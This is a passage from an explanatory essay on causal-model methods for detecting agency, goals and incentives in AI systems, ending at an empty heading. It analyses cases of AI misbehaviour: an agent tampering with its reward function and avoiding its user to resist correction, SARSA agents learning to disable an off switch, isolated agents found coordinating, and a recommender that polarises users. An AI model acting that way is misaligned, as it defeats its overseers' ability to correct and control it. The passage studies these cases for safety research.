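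Kenton and colleagues also offer the procedure as a thought experiment, in which a modeller works out how a system would respond to each change without making it. Tom Everitt went further in the forum comments, writing that the work's main value is to clarify concepts and that it is almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms exist. The objection that the procedure takes too many resources to run does not apply to this use. But the modeller must already know how the system would respond. She may know this for an idealised learner that maximises its reward, but for a real trained system it is often what she wants to find out.

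### One model written in two ways

Someone has to divide the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms before the algorithms can run. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises the deeper objection that nothing defines what makes a variable a mechanism. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who worked on that paper, had also worked on *Discovering Agents*.

In one example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right (S), moves towards it or away from it (D), and gets the cheese or doesn't (T). In an ordinary causal graph, S influences D and T, and D influences T. This graph contains no mechanisms, so it has no terminal edges and the algorithm finds no agent. But a modeller could also treat the location of the cheese as part of the mechanism that turns movements into cheese, and the mouse's response to it as a change of policy. The algorithm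 then finds an agent, even though the structure is the same.

Ryan Carey raised an earlier form of this objection in a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues. He wrote that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy and as a representation of the policy's influence on the world. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and doubted that such questions have right answers. In his view, the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to identify them.

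Everitt replied that a repeated game provides the division, as it does with the bandit algorithm. This partly answers the objection. The cheese's location is an observation if the experimenter moves the cheese for one trial and the mouse sees it, but it belongs to a mechanism if she moves the cheese for many trials and the mouse has to learn where it is, so the two versions of the model describe different experiments.

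The modeller still has to choose how long a round lasts. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese each morning and leaves it there all day, and the mouse finds it after a few tries. If each try is a round, the location is part of a mechanism and the mouse changes its policy every day. If each day is a round, the location is an object-level variable, which the mouse observes through its first few tries. To show agency under the second description, the experimenter would have to change something that lasts for many days. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the definition of an agent doesn't determine which to use.

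### A score instead of a label

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by working with ordinary causal graphs. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is another way to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. It scores how goal-directed a variable D is towards a utility function U by how well the hypothesis "D is optimising U" predicts D.

The hypothesis has to cover imperfect agents as well as perfect ones. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. Such a policy favours actions that serve the goal but assumes nothing else about the agent. MEG takes the one that best predicts the observed policy π and compares it with guessing at random:

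MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ (log π_me(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|))]

The maximum is over the policies π_me just described, and the sum is over the agent's decisions. Pa_D is what the agent observes at decision D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options it has there. For a single decision, the most random policies choose action d with probability proportional to exp(β·E[U | d]), given what the agent observes. The parameter β represents how rational the agent is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably.

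Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and U is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction is also 0.8, which corresponds to β = log 2. The calculation is:

Goal hypothesis: 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50
Random guessing: log 0.5 = −0.69
MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. If a mouse goes to the cheese in only eight out of ten trials, that record is still about seven times as probable if the mouse is pursuing the cheese as it is if the mouse moves at random.

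MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score. A simpler approach, which fixes β at 1, would count a mouse as more goal-directed if the modeller doubled all the utilities. They also prove that a system scores zero for any utility it can't affect. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the same utility function predicts both. They note that one could give the first mouse's score a negative sign.

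### When nobody knows the goal

A modeller may suspect that a recommender wants to change users' preferences without knowing in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues then calculate MEG for every utility function in a chosen class and take the highest score. The modeller can also name target variables and allow any utility function of them. If the only target is whether the mouse gets cheese, the mouse can want the cheese, want to avoid it or not care. For larger problems, they represent the utility function with a neural network and train it to improve the predictions. This search may miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

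They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 0.3 chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The goal gives a reward of 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

The first experiment used policies that moved at random 10% to 90% of the time. As randomness increased from 10% to 50%, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the score for an unknown utility fell from 26.1 to 2.9. At 90%, both scores were below 0.1.

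The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal.

| Length of the goal region in squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

According to MacDermott and colleagues, the middle column falls because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence of a deliberate attempt. The small rise at four squares doesn't fit this explanation. The scores for an unknown utility stay high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path well.

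The first row shows that the search can miss the best score. The true reward scores 37.8, so the best score in a class that includes it is at least that high, but the search found only 34.3 on average.

The two experiments also show how much the score depends on the kind of mistakes an agent makes. With a one-square goal, the optimal policy scores 37.8 for the true reward, but a policy that moves at random a tenth of the time scores only 2.4. A likely reason is that MEG models agents as less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward, whereas random moves near a cliff sometimes lose a lot. This second policy scores 26.1 with an unknown utility, so an investigator who didn't know the true reward would conclude that the agent was mainly pursuing something else.

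### Whether the arbitrariness goes away

MEG removes the need to mark variables as mechanisms, but the modeller still has to choose the possible decisions, the targets and the candidate utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score is "highly dependent" on the variables. With a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the target is its own actions. If the modeller leaves out the variable the system is optimising, the score may be misleadingly low.

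The score also depends on which actions the modeller lists, even when the behaviour stays the same. A mouse that always runs to the cheese on its right scores 0.69 if its options are "left" and "right". Adding "stay" to the list raises its score to log 3, or 1.10. If the modeller instead divides "right" into "run right" and "walk right", the score falls to 0.41, because the goal of getting cheese doesn't predict which of the two it will choose.

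Without interventions on mechanisms, MEG can also give a high score to an object that succeeds by accident. Suppose a rock could have been any of ten sizes and is exactly the right size to block a pipe. If the utility is 1 for a blocked pipe and 0 otherwise, the rock gets the highest possible score, log 10, or about 2.30. Kenton and colleagues designed their test to exclude this kind of accidental success. If the pipe's width varies evenly over ten values and the rock fits only one of them, the rock's score drops to zero. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG under interventions but leave this to future work.

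MEG can also fail to distinguish goals from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables S d-separates the decision from the target T, the system is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. They consider this useful because an investigator can find evidence of a distant goal by looking at what the system does tomorrow. But the mouse on the ice, which always goes right, scores 0.69 both for wanting the right-hand square and for wanting cheese. The test for terminal edges can distinguish the two.

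So MEG mostly shifts the arbitrary choices rather than removing them. This is still useful because a modeller has to declare the targets and utility functions, and others can recalculate the score with different ones. MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a given set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals, and it makes sense that different variables give different scores. But an analyst can't use either method to confirm that she has measured the right things.

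### Replies and later measures

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They imagine a mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. In a second version, the grid contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

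MEG gives a score of zero in both cases, however the mouse behaves. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. But if the score measures evidence, zero is correct, because nobody could learn what the mouse wants by watching it there. An experimenter could find out by putting cheese in the grid.

Their argument about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat now or later. If these goals predict the same behaviour in every trial, they get the same score. A further trial can distinguish any two of them, but one can always describe a more specific goal. The practical response is to test the distinctions that matter for safety and to state which ones the experiment left open.

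Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that smell the cheese, watch each other and move at the same time. Each decision then depends on the other, which creates a loop in the causal graph, and they argue that such mutual influence makes goal-directedness too hard to compute. Part of the difficulty comes from their set-up, in which each mouse sees the other's move as it happens. Kenton and colleagues represent strategic dependence as links between the mice's decision rules, and they allow those links to form loops. The computation needed to solve such games does grow quickly, though, and a goal-directedness score that treats the other mouse as a fixed part of the environment may fail once that mouse adapts.

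Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be detected by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because the classifiers used raw weights, whereas the probing research that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise uses a network's activations. They recommend simulating many interacting agents and observing how goal-directed behaviour arises, instead of trying to detect goals directly.

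Later measures are meant to separate a system's goals from its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what its capabilities would allow, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds an analysis of internal representations.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines agency without referring to goals. It requires that the available state does not fully determine a system's actions, that those actions change what happens next, and that the system is harder to predict in one direction of time than in the other. These conditions also depend on which variables the investigator treats as the state and the action. They can disagree completely with MEG. A mouse that sees the cheese and always goes straight to it gets the highest MEG score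 but fails the first condition, because the location of the cheese fully determines what the mouse does.

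## Deciding how many agents there are

A machine learning system can contain several parts, each learning towards its own target. A modeller can draw each part as a separate agent or the whole system as one agent, and the two diagrams can give opposite answers about what the system tries to control. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with actor-critic reinforcement learning, a common family of methods in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor uses those predictions to choose an action.

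### The critic adapts before the actor

They reduce the method to a single step. The critic produces Q, a list with one predicted reward for each possible action. The actor chooses an action A, which influences the state S, and the state determines the reward R. Neither component has the reward as its utility:

Actor: Y = Q(A), the predicted reward for the chosen action
Critic: W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is accurate

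Suppose the reward is 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. Action 1 reaches the good state with probability 0.9, and action 2 with probability 0.1. If an action earns the reward with probability p and the critic predicts q, the critic's expected score for that action is

−[p(1 − p) + (p − q)²].

This is highest when q equals p, so the critic learns to predict (0.9, 0.1). The actor then chooses action 1, and the system earns 0.9 on average.

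Now an experimenter swaps the two probabilities. While the critic still predicts (0.9, 0.1), the actor keeps choosing action 1, and the average reward falls to 0.1. The actor switches to action 2 only after the critic learns to predict (0.1, 0.9).

Algorithm 1 can detect this order because it holds the other mechanisms fixed. With the critic's decision rule fixed, the actor does not respond to changes in where its actions lead, but the critic still responds to them when the actor's rule is fixed. The actor responds to the state only through the critic, so the mechanised graph has an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule but none to the actor's rule. The terminal edges run from Y's mechanism to the actor's rule and from W's mechanism to the critic's rule. No terminal edge joins the two pairs, so Algorithm 2 correctly reports two agents.

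The result depends on the actor trying both actions, because the critic is scored only on the action taken. Suppose the actor always chooses action 1, and the critic has an inaccurate estimate of 0.05 for action 2. After the exchange, its estimate for action 1 falls to 0.1, which is still above 0.05, so the actor never tries action 2 and the critic's estimate for it is never corrected. Most reinforcement learning includes some random exploration, which prevents this.

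### Leaving out the actor

In a private communication in 2019, Paul Christiano used actor-critic systems to question incentive analysis. According to Kenton and colleagues, his doubt arose from a seemingly reasonable diagram in which the critic is the only agent. The diagram treats the actor as a chance node, since the actor seems only to follow the critic's advice.

In that diagram, arrows run from A to S, S to R and R to W. Arrows also run from Q and A to the prediction Y, and from Y to W. The only directed path from the critic's decision to its utility is Q → Y → W. A variable can have an instrumental control incentive only if it lies on such a path, so the diagram rules out incentives on both the state S and the reward R. Yet the system as a whole learns to choose whichever action brings about the rewarded state. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system is trying to influence both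 variables "in an intuitive and practical sense".

In this model, the actor learns over many episodes which action the critic rates highest, so the critic influences the actor's decision rule. An ordinary influence diagram has no node for a decision rule, so it cannot show this influence. Adding an arrow from Q to A would wrongly imply that the actor reads the critic's predictions afresh in each episode.

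Some actors do read the predictions each time, so their diagram needs the arrow from Q to A. The arrow creates the path Q → A → S → R → W, so the graph admits incentives on the state and the reward. But the diagram is still misleading if the critic is its only agent, because a critic that planned for the actor's reaction would prefer predictable rewards to high ones. Suppose action 2 always earns exactly 0.5. If the critic truthfully predicts (0.9, 0.5), the actor chooses action 1 and the critic's expected score is −0.09. If the critic predicts (0.2, 0.5) instead, the actor chooses action 2 and the critic gets a perfect score of 0, while the average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Ordinary critics don't plan like this, because their training adjusts each prediction towards the observed reward and ignores how the new prediction will affect the actor's choice.

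### Two accurate diagrams

Drawing both the actor and the critic as agents corrects the mistake and makes the diagram accurate. But the single-agent criterion does not apply to a diagram with two agents, and using it on each agent separately would give the same false reassurance as before. The actor's decision affects the actor's utility only through A → Y, and the critic's decision affects the critic's utility only through Q → Y → W. Separate checks would miss the path through the state and the reward, because it runs from the actor's decision to the critic's utility.

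The other repair leaves out Q, Y and W. This gives the diagram A → S → R, where the action is the decision and the reward is the utility. The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward. In the example, action 1 earns 0.9 on average, but it would earn 0.1 if the state took the value it would have had under action 2.

Kenton and colleagues say the coarse diagram accurately describes the same system, but they don't prove it. Without a proof, a modeller could keep redrawing a system until the conclusion matched her intuition. She needs a rule for when she may merge several agents into one.

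### When a group can be modelled as one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond propose treating a group as a single agent if doing so correctly predicts its behaviour. Many philosophers set further requirements, such as shared intentions. The behavioural standard can also apply to a school of fish avoiding a predator, or to a market whose buyers and sellers want different things. The paper's main concern is that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone.

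The rule compares a detailed model with a coarse one. To make the comparison, the modeller has to specify:

- which detailed variables each coarse variable stands for (some can be left out, but none can belong to two coarse variables);
- how to translate the values of the detailed variables into coarse values; and
- how to translate changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the coarse ones.

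She can now predict the effect of a change in two ways. She can make the change in the detailed model, let the agents settle into an equilibrium and translate the outcome. Or she can translate the change and let the coarse model settle. The coarse model is a *mechanised abstraction* if both routes always give the same result:

P_{S(M; y)}(τ(V)) = P_{S(M*; ω(y))}(V*)

Here M and M* are the detailed and coarse mechanism models, V and V* are their object-level variables, and y is the change. τ translates values, and ω translates changes. S is the set of solutions, so if the agents could reach several equilibria, the coarse model has to reproduce all the resulting distributions and add none. The equation must hold for every change that ω covers, and when there is no change. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible setting of a coarse mechanism corresponds to some change in the detailed model.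 Otherwise, the coarse model could make predictions about changes that have no counterpart in the detailed one.

The modeller then checks whether a mechanism in the coarse model responds rationally to some utility function. Every policy maximises a constant utility, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

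The actor-critic system passes. Let s be the chance that an action leads to the good state, and let r₁ and r₀ be the chances of a reward in the good and bad states. The critic predicts

s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₀

for each action, and the actor picks the action with the higher prediction. The single agent in the coarse model calculates the same quantity and picks the action with the higher value. The two models therefore choose the same action however the experimenter sets these probabilities. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction and that its agent maximises the reward. This justifies using the coarse diagram to find the incentives on the state and the reward.

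The proof assumes the critic's predictions are correct for both actions, including the one the actor does not take, so it doesn't cover the system that got stuck on action 1 because it had underestimated action 2. The coarse model also leaves out changes to the critic. If an engineer freezes the critic's predictions at (0.9, 0.1) and the actual probabilities are then swapped, the actor will keep choosing action 1, while the coarse model predicts action 2. Anyone who plans to control the system by altering its critic needs the two-agent diagram.

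### Shared goals and hidden connections

Two agents with the same goal don't always form a collective agent. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If both choose 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But a single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. The coarse model, which has only this single agent, therefore leaves out the equilibrium where both choose 0, so it is not a mechanised abstraction. Algorithm 2 would merge these agents anyway, as it merged the human and the robot in the assistance game.

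The answer changes if each agent chooses as if the other will see its choice and respond in the best way. Both then choose 1, and the single-agent model becomes a strong abstraction. So whether the pair counts as one agent depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

Jørgensen and colleagues also give conditions meant to rule out collective agency, so that grouping parts that never adapt does not produce something that adapts. They conclude that the mechanism of a variable in the coarse model cannot be a non-trivial agent if the coarse model is a strong abstraction, every detailed mechanism behind the variable stays fixed whatever the other mechanisms do, and the translation keeps all the distinctions between values of the variable's direct causes.

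The earlier thermometer example suggests that this result holds only if no omitted variable does the adapting. The workshop's way of reading blueprints is fixed, but in a model that leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism adapts to the temperature scale. A modeller who checks the listed parts of a system one by one could therefore miss an agent.

The modeller could also be wrong about which parts influence each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been coordinating.

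### A thousand citizens and five countries

The actor-critic abstraction keeps one agent's decision and leaves out the other's. Jørgensen and colleagues studied a case in which many agents merge into one. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, where each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility rises with the country's pollution up to a point and falls with the world total. A tax or an information campaign can reduce how much citizens value pollution. The simulation tests whether each country then behaves like one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's.

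Whether a country can be modelled as one agent depends on how it votes. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their true preferences, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Suppose a country has two citizens who, leaving out the world total, get utilities of 0.6q − q² and 0.4q − q² from pollution level q. Their total utility is q − 2q², which is highest at q = 0.25. A tax that subtracts 0.2q from either citizen's utility changes the total to 0.8q − 2q² and the best level to 0.2. Because the result is the same whichever citizen is taxed, the country behaves exactly like one agent with the summed utility.

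Under median voting, the effect of a tax depends on who pays it. If three citizens prefer pollution levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, lowering the highest preference to 0.5 leaves the median at 0.2. Lowering the middle citizen's preference by 0.1 instead would reduce the country's pollution. The country may still behave like one agent, but taxes affect its preferences in a more complicated way.

Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to learn this translation, then tested the resulting predictions on 500 others. Their baseline assumed that pollution would stay at its pre-intervention levels. The table gives the average absolute error, summed over the five countries.

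| Voting method | Error when each country is one agent | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating each country as an agent works well for the first two methods, but it does worse than the baseline when a randomly selected citizen decides for everyone. After each draw, the country still pursues that citizen's goal, but the model doesn't specify who was selected.

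The baseline is also weak because it ignores the interventions. A better comparison would be a network that predicts pollution directly from the taxes, without representing countries as agents. This would show how much of the accuracy comes from assuming collective agency and how much from the network's flexibility. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and they chose simple assumptions over realistic ones.

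### Incentives that no single agent has

A modeller who finds an abstraction with one agent can apply the single-agent tests to its diagram. This approach doesn't help when no such abstraction exists.

Researchers have planned a more general test for years. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues announced a second part that would cover several actions and agents. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues listed the same extension as future work. Hammond and colleagues hoped in 2023 that their causal games would provide the basis for it. Kenton and colleagues called for a concept for the joint influence of the actor and the critic on the state and the reward. None of these works defines an incentive for several agents, and neither does *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*.

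Extending the single-agent criterion to look for a path from any agent's decision to any agent's utility works in some systems but not others. It gives the right answer in the actor-critic system, where it finds the path A → S → R → W. But if a factory's waste kills fish and reduces a fisherman's catch, a path runs from the factory's decision through the fish to the fisherman's utility, even though the factory may have no interest in either. The two cases differ in their decision rules. The actor's rule responds to the critic's, which responds to the way actions produce rewards, while the factory's rule would stay the same if the fish became immune to its waste. A useful definition would probably have to include these links between mechanisms, which an ordinary game graph does not show.

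### One system at several times

The number of agents can also be unclear when there is only one machine. A modeller can draw a robot whose goal may change tomorrow as a single agent throughout, or as a series of agents that each choose one action. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this choice can determine whether the analysis predicts that the robot will resist correction.

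Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each either +1 or −1, determine its reward:

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts with the wrong values, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both values. The agent can also step on tiles that reverse the sign of either value.

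Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. An agent that does the intended task gets a final reward of 1. If it avoids the user and gathers only rocks, it gets 2. If it also reverses the sign for diamonds and gathers everything, it gets 3. An ordinary reinforcement learner that maximises the reward it receives will therefore tamper with its reward function. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the later reward function to the later reward.

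The diagram shows tampering only because the modeller marked the two numbers as a reward function. In a standard model of states, actions and rewards, the tiles are just part of the environment, and stepping on them is an ordinary way to earn reward. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on how the numbers are interpreted.

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function. At each step, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them with its current reward function, so changing its future reward function no longer directly improves the score. But the agent may change its plans from one step to the next. It might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, and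 the agent can either plan for it or ignore it.

If the agent plans for changes to its reward function, the causal model assigns each action to a separate agent with its own utility. Today's agent calculates that if it avoids the user, its successor will gather the two rocks, which are worth 2 by today's reward function. If it meets the user, its successor will gather only the diamond, which is worth −1. It therefore has an incentive to preserve its reward function, and avoids the user. In the model, this incentive corresponds to a path from today's action through tomorrow's reward function to tomorrow's action, and from there to the outcome that determines the utility of today's agent.

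If the agent ignores the inconsistency, the diagram contains only one agent. The agent chooses today's action as if it will control every later action and still pursue today's goal. It therefore expects to gather two rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The diagram has no path from tomorrow's reward function to today's utility. The agent lets the user correct it and then gathers the diamond as intended.

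The single-agent diagram represents the calculation behind today's choice, which falsely assumes that tomorrow's action will follow today's reward function rather than tomorrow's. To decide how many agents to draw, a modeller therefore has to find out what the learning algorithm assumes about its later actions. She can't decide by counting robots or by asking what will actually happen. If she draws one agent but the algorithm plans for changes to its goal, the diagram will show no incentive to resist correction, even though the robot will avoid its user.

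Standard algorithms seem to differ on this point. Q-learning updates its estimates as if its next action will be the best available, while SARSA uses the action it actually takes next. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to its goal, while some versions of SARSA may plan for them. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* reports a similar difference for systems whose actions a human can override. SARSA tries to disable its off switch when it learns from the overridden actions, but Q-learning does not. Experiments in small grid environments confirmed this.

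Neither kind of agent is safer in every situation. An agent that preserves its reward function protects it from accidental damage as well as from the user's corrections. Both results also assume that the reward function does not affect the environment directly, and that it scores states of the environment rather than its own later values. If other agents can read a robot's reward function, for example, the robot may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The result for the agent that plans for changes also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the environment works. Otherwise, the agent might tamper with the reward function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

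A designer can also avoid the conflict between successive agents by giving every action the same fixed goal. In direct learning, the agent tries to satisfy the user's true preferences, which it cannot observe, and treats what the user says or does as evidence about them. A correction then changes the agent's beliefs about how to achieve its goal, but not the goal itself. In the grid example, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible. Another version maximises the reward function that the user would have chosen if a fixed, safe policy had been in control. This agent has no reason to influence the user's actual choice except to learn more.

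These designs can still give an agent an incentive to obtain information, which it might do in harmful ways, such as interrogating the user. Direct learning also relies on the designer to specify how the user's behaviour reflects their preferences. The agent can't learn this relationship from data, because it never observes the preferences. If the designer gets the relationship wrong, the agent may treat a correction as uninformative and carry on as before.

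## A goal that was learned from the people it is meant to protect

Rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks seemed to remove its incentive to change users' opinions, because a user's opinions after reading a post could not affect the reward. Everitt and colleagues concluded from their 2021 diagram that this system has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. Kenton and colleagues found that this conclusion depends on how the company builds the click predictor, which the diagram does not show. Companies commonly train such predictors on records of past users. If earlier posts had already shifted those users' opinions, the predictor learned how people click after a recommender has influenced them.

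### Two predictors that fit one diagram

The redesigned diagram shows only that predicted clicks depend on the post and on a model of the user's original opinion. The designers want a predictor for that original, moderate user. As before, this predictor predicts 0.50 clicks for the calm post and 0.40 for the polarising one, so the system shows the calm post.

Suppose the company instead fits the predictor to its logs. Every user in the logs started out moderate, but polarising posts made 80% of their readers extreme before they decided whether to click. The logs therefore show clicks on 80% of polarising posts and 50% of calm ones. The diagram stays the same because this predictor takes the same inputs as the other one. But its predictions are now 0.80 for polarising posts and 0.50 for calm ones, so the redesigned system polarises its users just as the original did.

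If polarising posts make users extreme with probability s, the log-trained predictor gives the polarising post a score of

0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.5s.

The calm post always scores 0.50, so the polarising post wins when s is greater than 0.2.

| Chance that a polarising post makes a user extreme (s) | Predicted clicks, polarising | Predicted clicks, calm | Post the system shows |
|---|---|---|---|
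| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Polarising |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Polarising |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Calm |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Calm |

A mechanised graph can show this dependence because, unlike an ordinary diagram, it includes the functions behind the variables. An arrow runs from the mechanism of opinion to the mechanism of predicted clicks, since the company would have a different predictor if people's opinions shifted less easily. A second arrow runs from the mechanism of predicted clicks to the recommender's decision rule.

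An experimenter could test for this path with simulated users. If she makes them shift less easily but keeps the old predictor, retraining the recommender changes nothing, because the reward is the same. If she also collects new logs and refits the predictor, the recommender switches to calm posts.

### Why the adaptation matters

Kenton and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. A system that would change its choice of posts if people responded differently is influencing them systematically. Otherwise, the influence is incidental.

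We can distinguish these cases by their click probabilities. In the earlier variant, moderate users click on polarising posts with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, so the log-trained score is 0.6 + 0.3s, which is above 0.50 whatever the value of s. The system therefore shows polarising posts even if they change nobody's mind, and any polarisation is a side effect. With the original probability of 0.4, the system shows them only if they change enough minds.

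Once the company has fixed the predictor, the system gains nothing from an actual change of opinion. If a user read the polarising post and stayed moderate, the reward would still be 0.80. The definition of an instrumental control incentive depends on exactly this case, so the 2021 verdict of no incentive is correct. But the system chooses the polarising post because such posts made earlier users extreme, and extreme users click more. A designer who relied on the verdict to prevent polarisation would still have a system that shows users polarising posts.

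Adding the earlier users to the ordinary diagram would not fix this. Their posts, opinions and clicks come before the predictor, so today's decision can't affect them and the graphical test would still find no path. The key fact is that earlier and present users change their minds in the same way, which an ordinary diagram cannot express.

If the company refits the predictor every month, there is an ordinary path from today's post to next month's reward. The post affects today's opinions and clicks, which affect next month's predictor and therefore the reward. A system that optimises over several months could then have an instrumental control incentive on opinion even by the 2021 definition.

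### The original warning

Everitt and colleagues had recognized part of the problem. They wrote that the predictor must estimate whether the original user would click, excluding any effect of earlier posts on her opinion. They suggested training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would receive if the site offered that post individually.

This works if opinions change slowly. Suppose a polarising post affects a user's opinion only after she has decided whether to click on it. A new user clicks on her first polarising post with probability 0.4 and on her second with probability 0.8. Data from single posts shown to new users would give the correct figure of 0.4, while ordinary logs would give a higher one.

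In the running example, though, the post changes the user's opinion before she clicks. A polarising post offered on its own would still get 0.80. The method also requires users the site has not yet influenced, and an established site may have few.

Kenton and colleagues think the predictions in the 2021 paper were probably meant to be derived in another way, which a later paper describes in more detail. They object that a reader cannot tell from the diagram which derivation it represents. Tom Everitt worked on all three papers, so he is partly correcting his own earlier analysis.

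### Path-specific objectives

The later paper, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), calls part of an environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example. There may be no acceptable ranking of beliefs to reward, and even if there were, people might not trust the designers to write it down. Other parts can be delicate for legal reasons. For instance, a trading system might break the law if it deliberately moved a market price.

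Their method leaves the environment as it is and changes what the agent optimises:

1. Divide the state of the environment into a delicate part, which the agent should not use as a means to its goal, and a robust part, which it may use.
2. Choose a default action and estimate how the delicate part would develop if the agent took it.
3. Score each possible action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would under the default, while everything else responded to the action as usual.
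4. Train the agent to maximise this score.

When there are later actions, the calculation also needs a policy for them. Farquhar and colleagues use the policy that the agent currently expects its future self to follow.

For a recommender that shows one post, with the calm post as the default, the path-specific score and the log-trained score differ in a single term:

Path-specific score: Σ_o P(click | post, o) P(o | calm post)
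Log-trained score: Σ_o P(click | post, o) P(o | post)

The sum is over the opinions a user might hold. After a calm post she is certainly moderate, so the polarising post's path-specific score is 0.4. Its log-trained score uses the opinions that the polarising post produces, and is 0.80.

In this simple case, the company could estimate the path-specific score from its logs if it recorded opinions as well as clicks. It would look at the 20% of readers who stayed moderate after a polarising post and find that they clicked 40% of the time. This assumes that these readers don't differ from the others in some way that also affects clicking.

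Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate how the delicate part would develop.

| Baseline | Value used for the user's opinion | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The opinion she would have under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State | The opinion predicted by a rule for how opinions normally change | Knowledge of that normal change |
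| Fixed | The opinion she has now | A record of it, and little expected change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as approximations. They interpret the 2021 proposal as a fixed baseline because it freezes a model of the user's preferences. Current-RF optimisation, which scores imagined futures with the agent's present reward function, is also a fixed baseline, in which the reward function is the delicate part.

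Whichever baseline the designer chooses, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. The predictor trained on logs breaks this requirement because it assigns each post the opinions that the post tends to produce.

A policy baseline does leave one link between the mechanisms. If calm posts started to change opinions too, the estimated opinions would change, and the recommender's policy might change with them. The policy would still not depend on how polarising posts change people, the influence that worried the designers.

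### Results and limits

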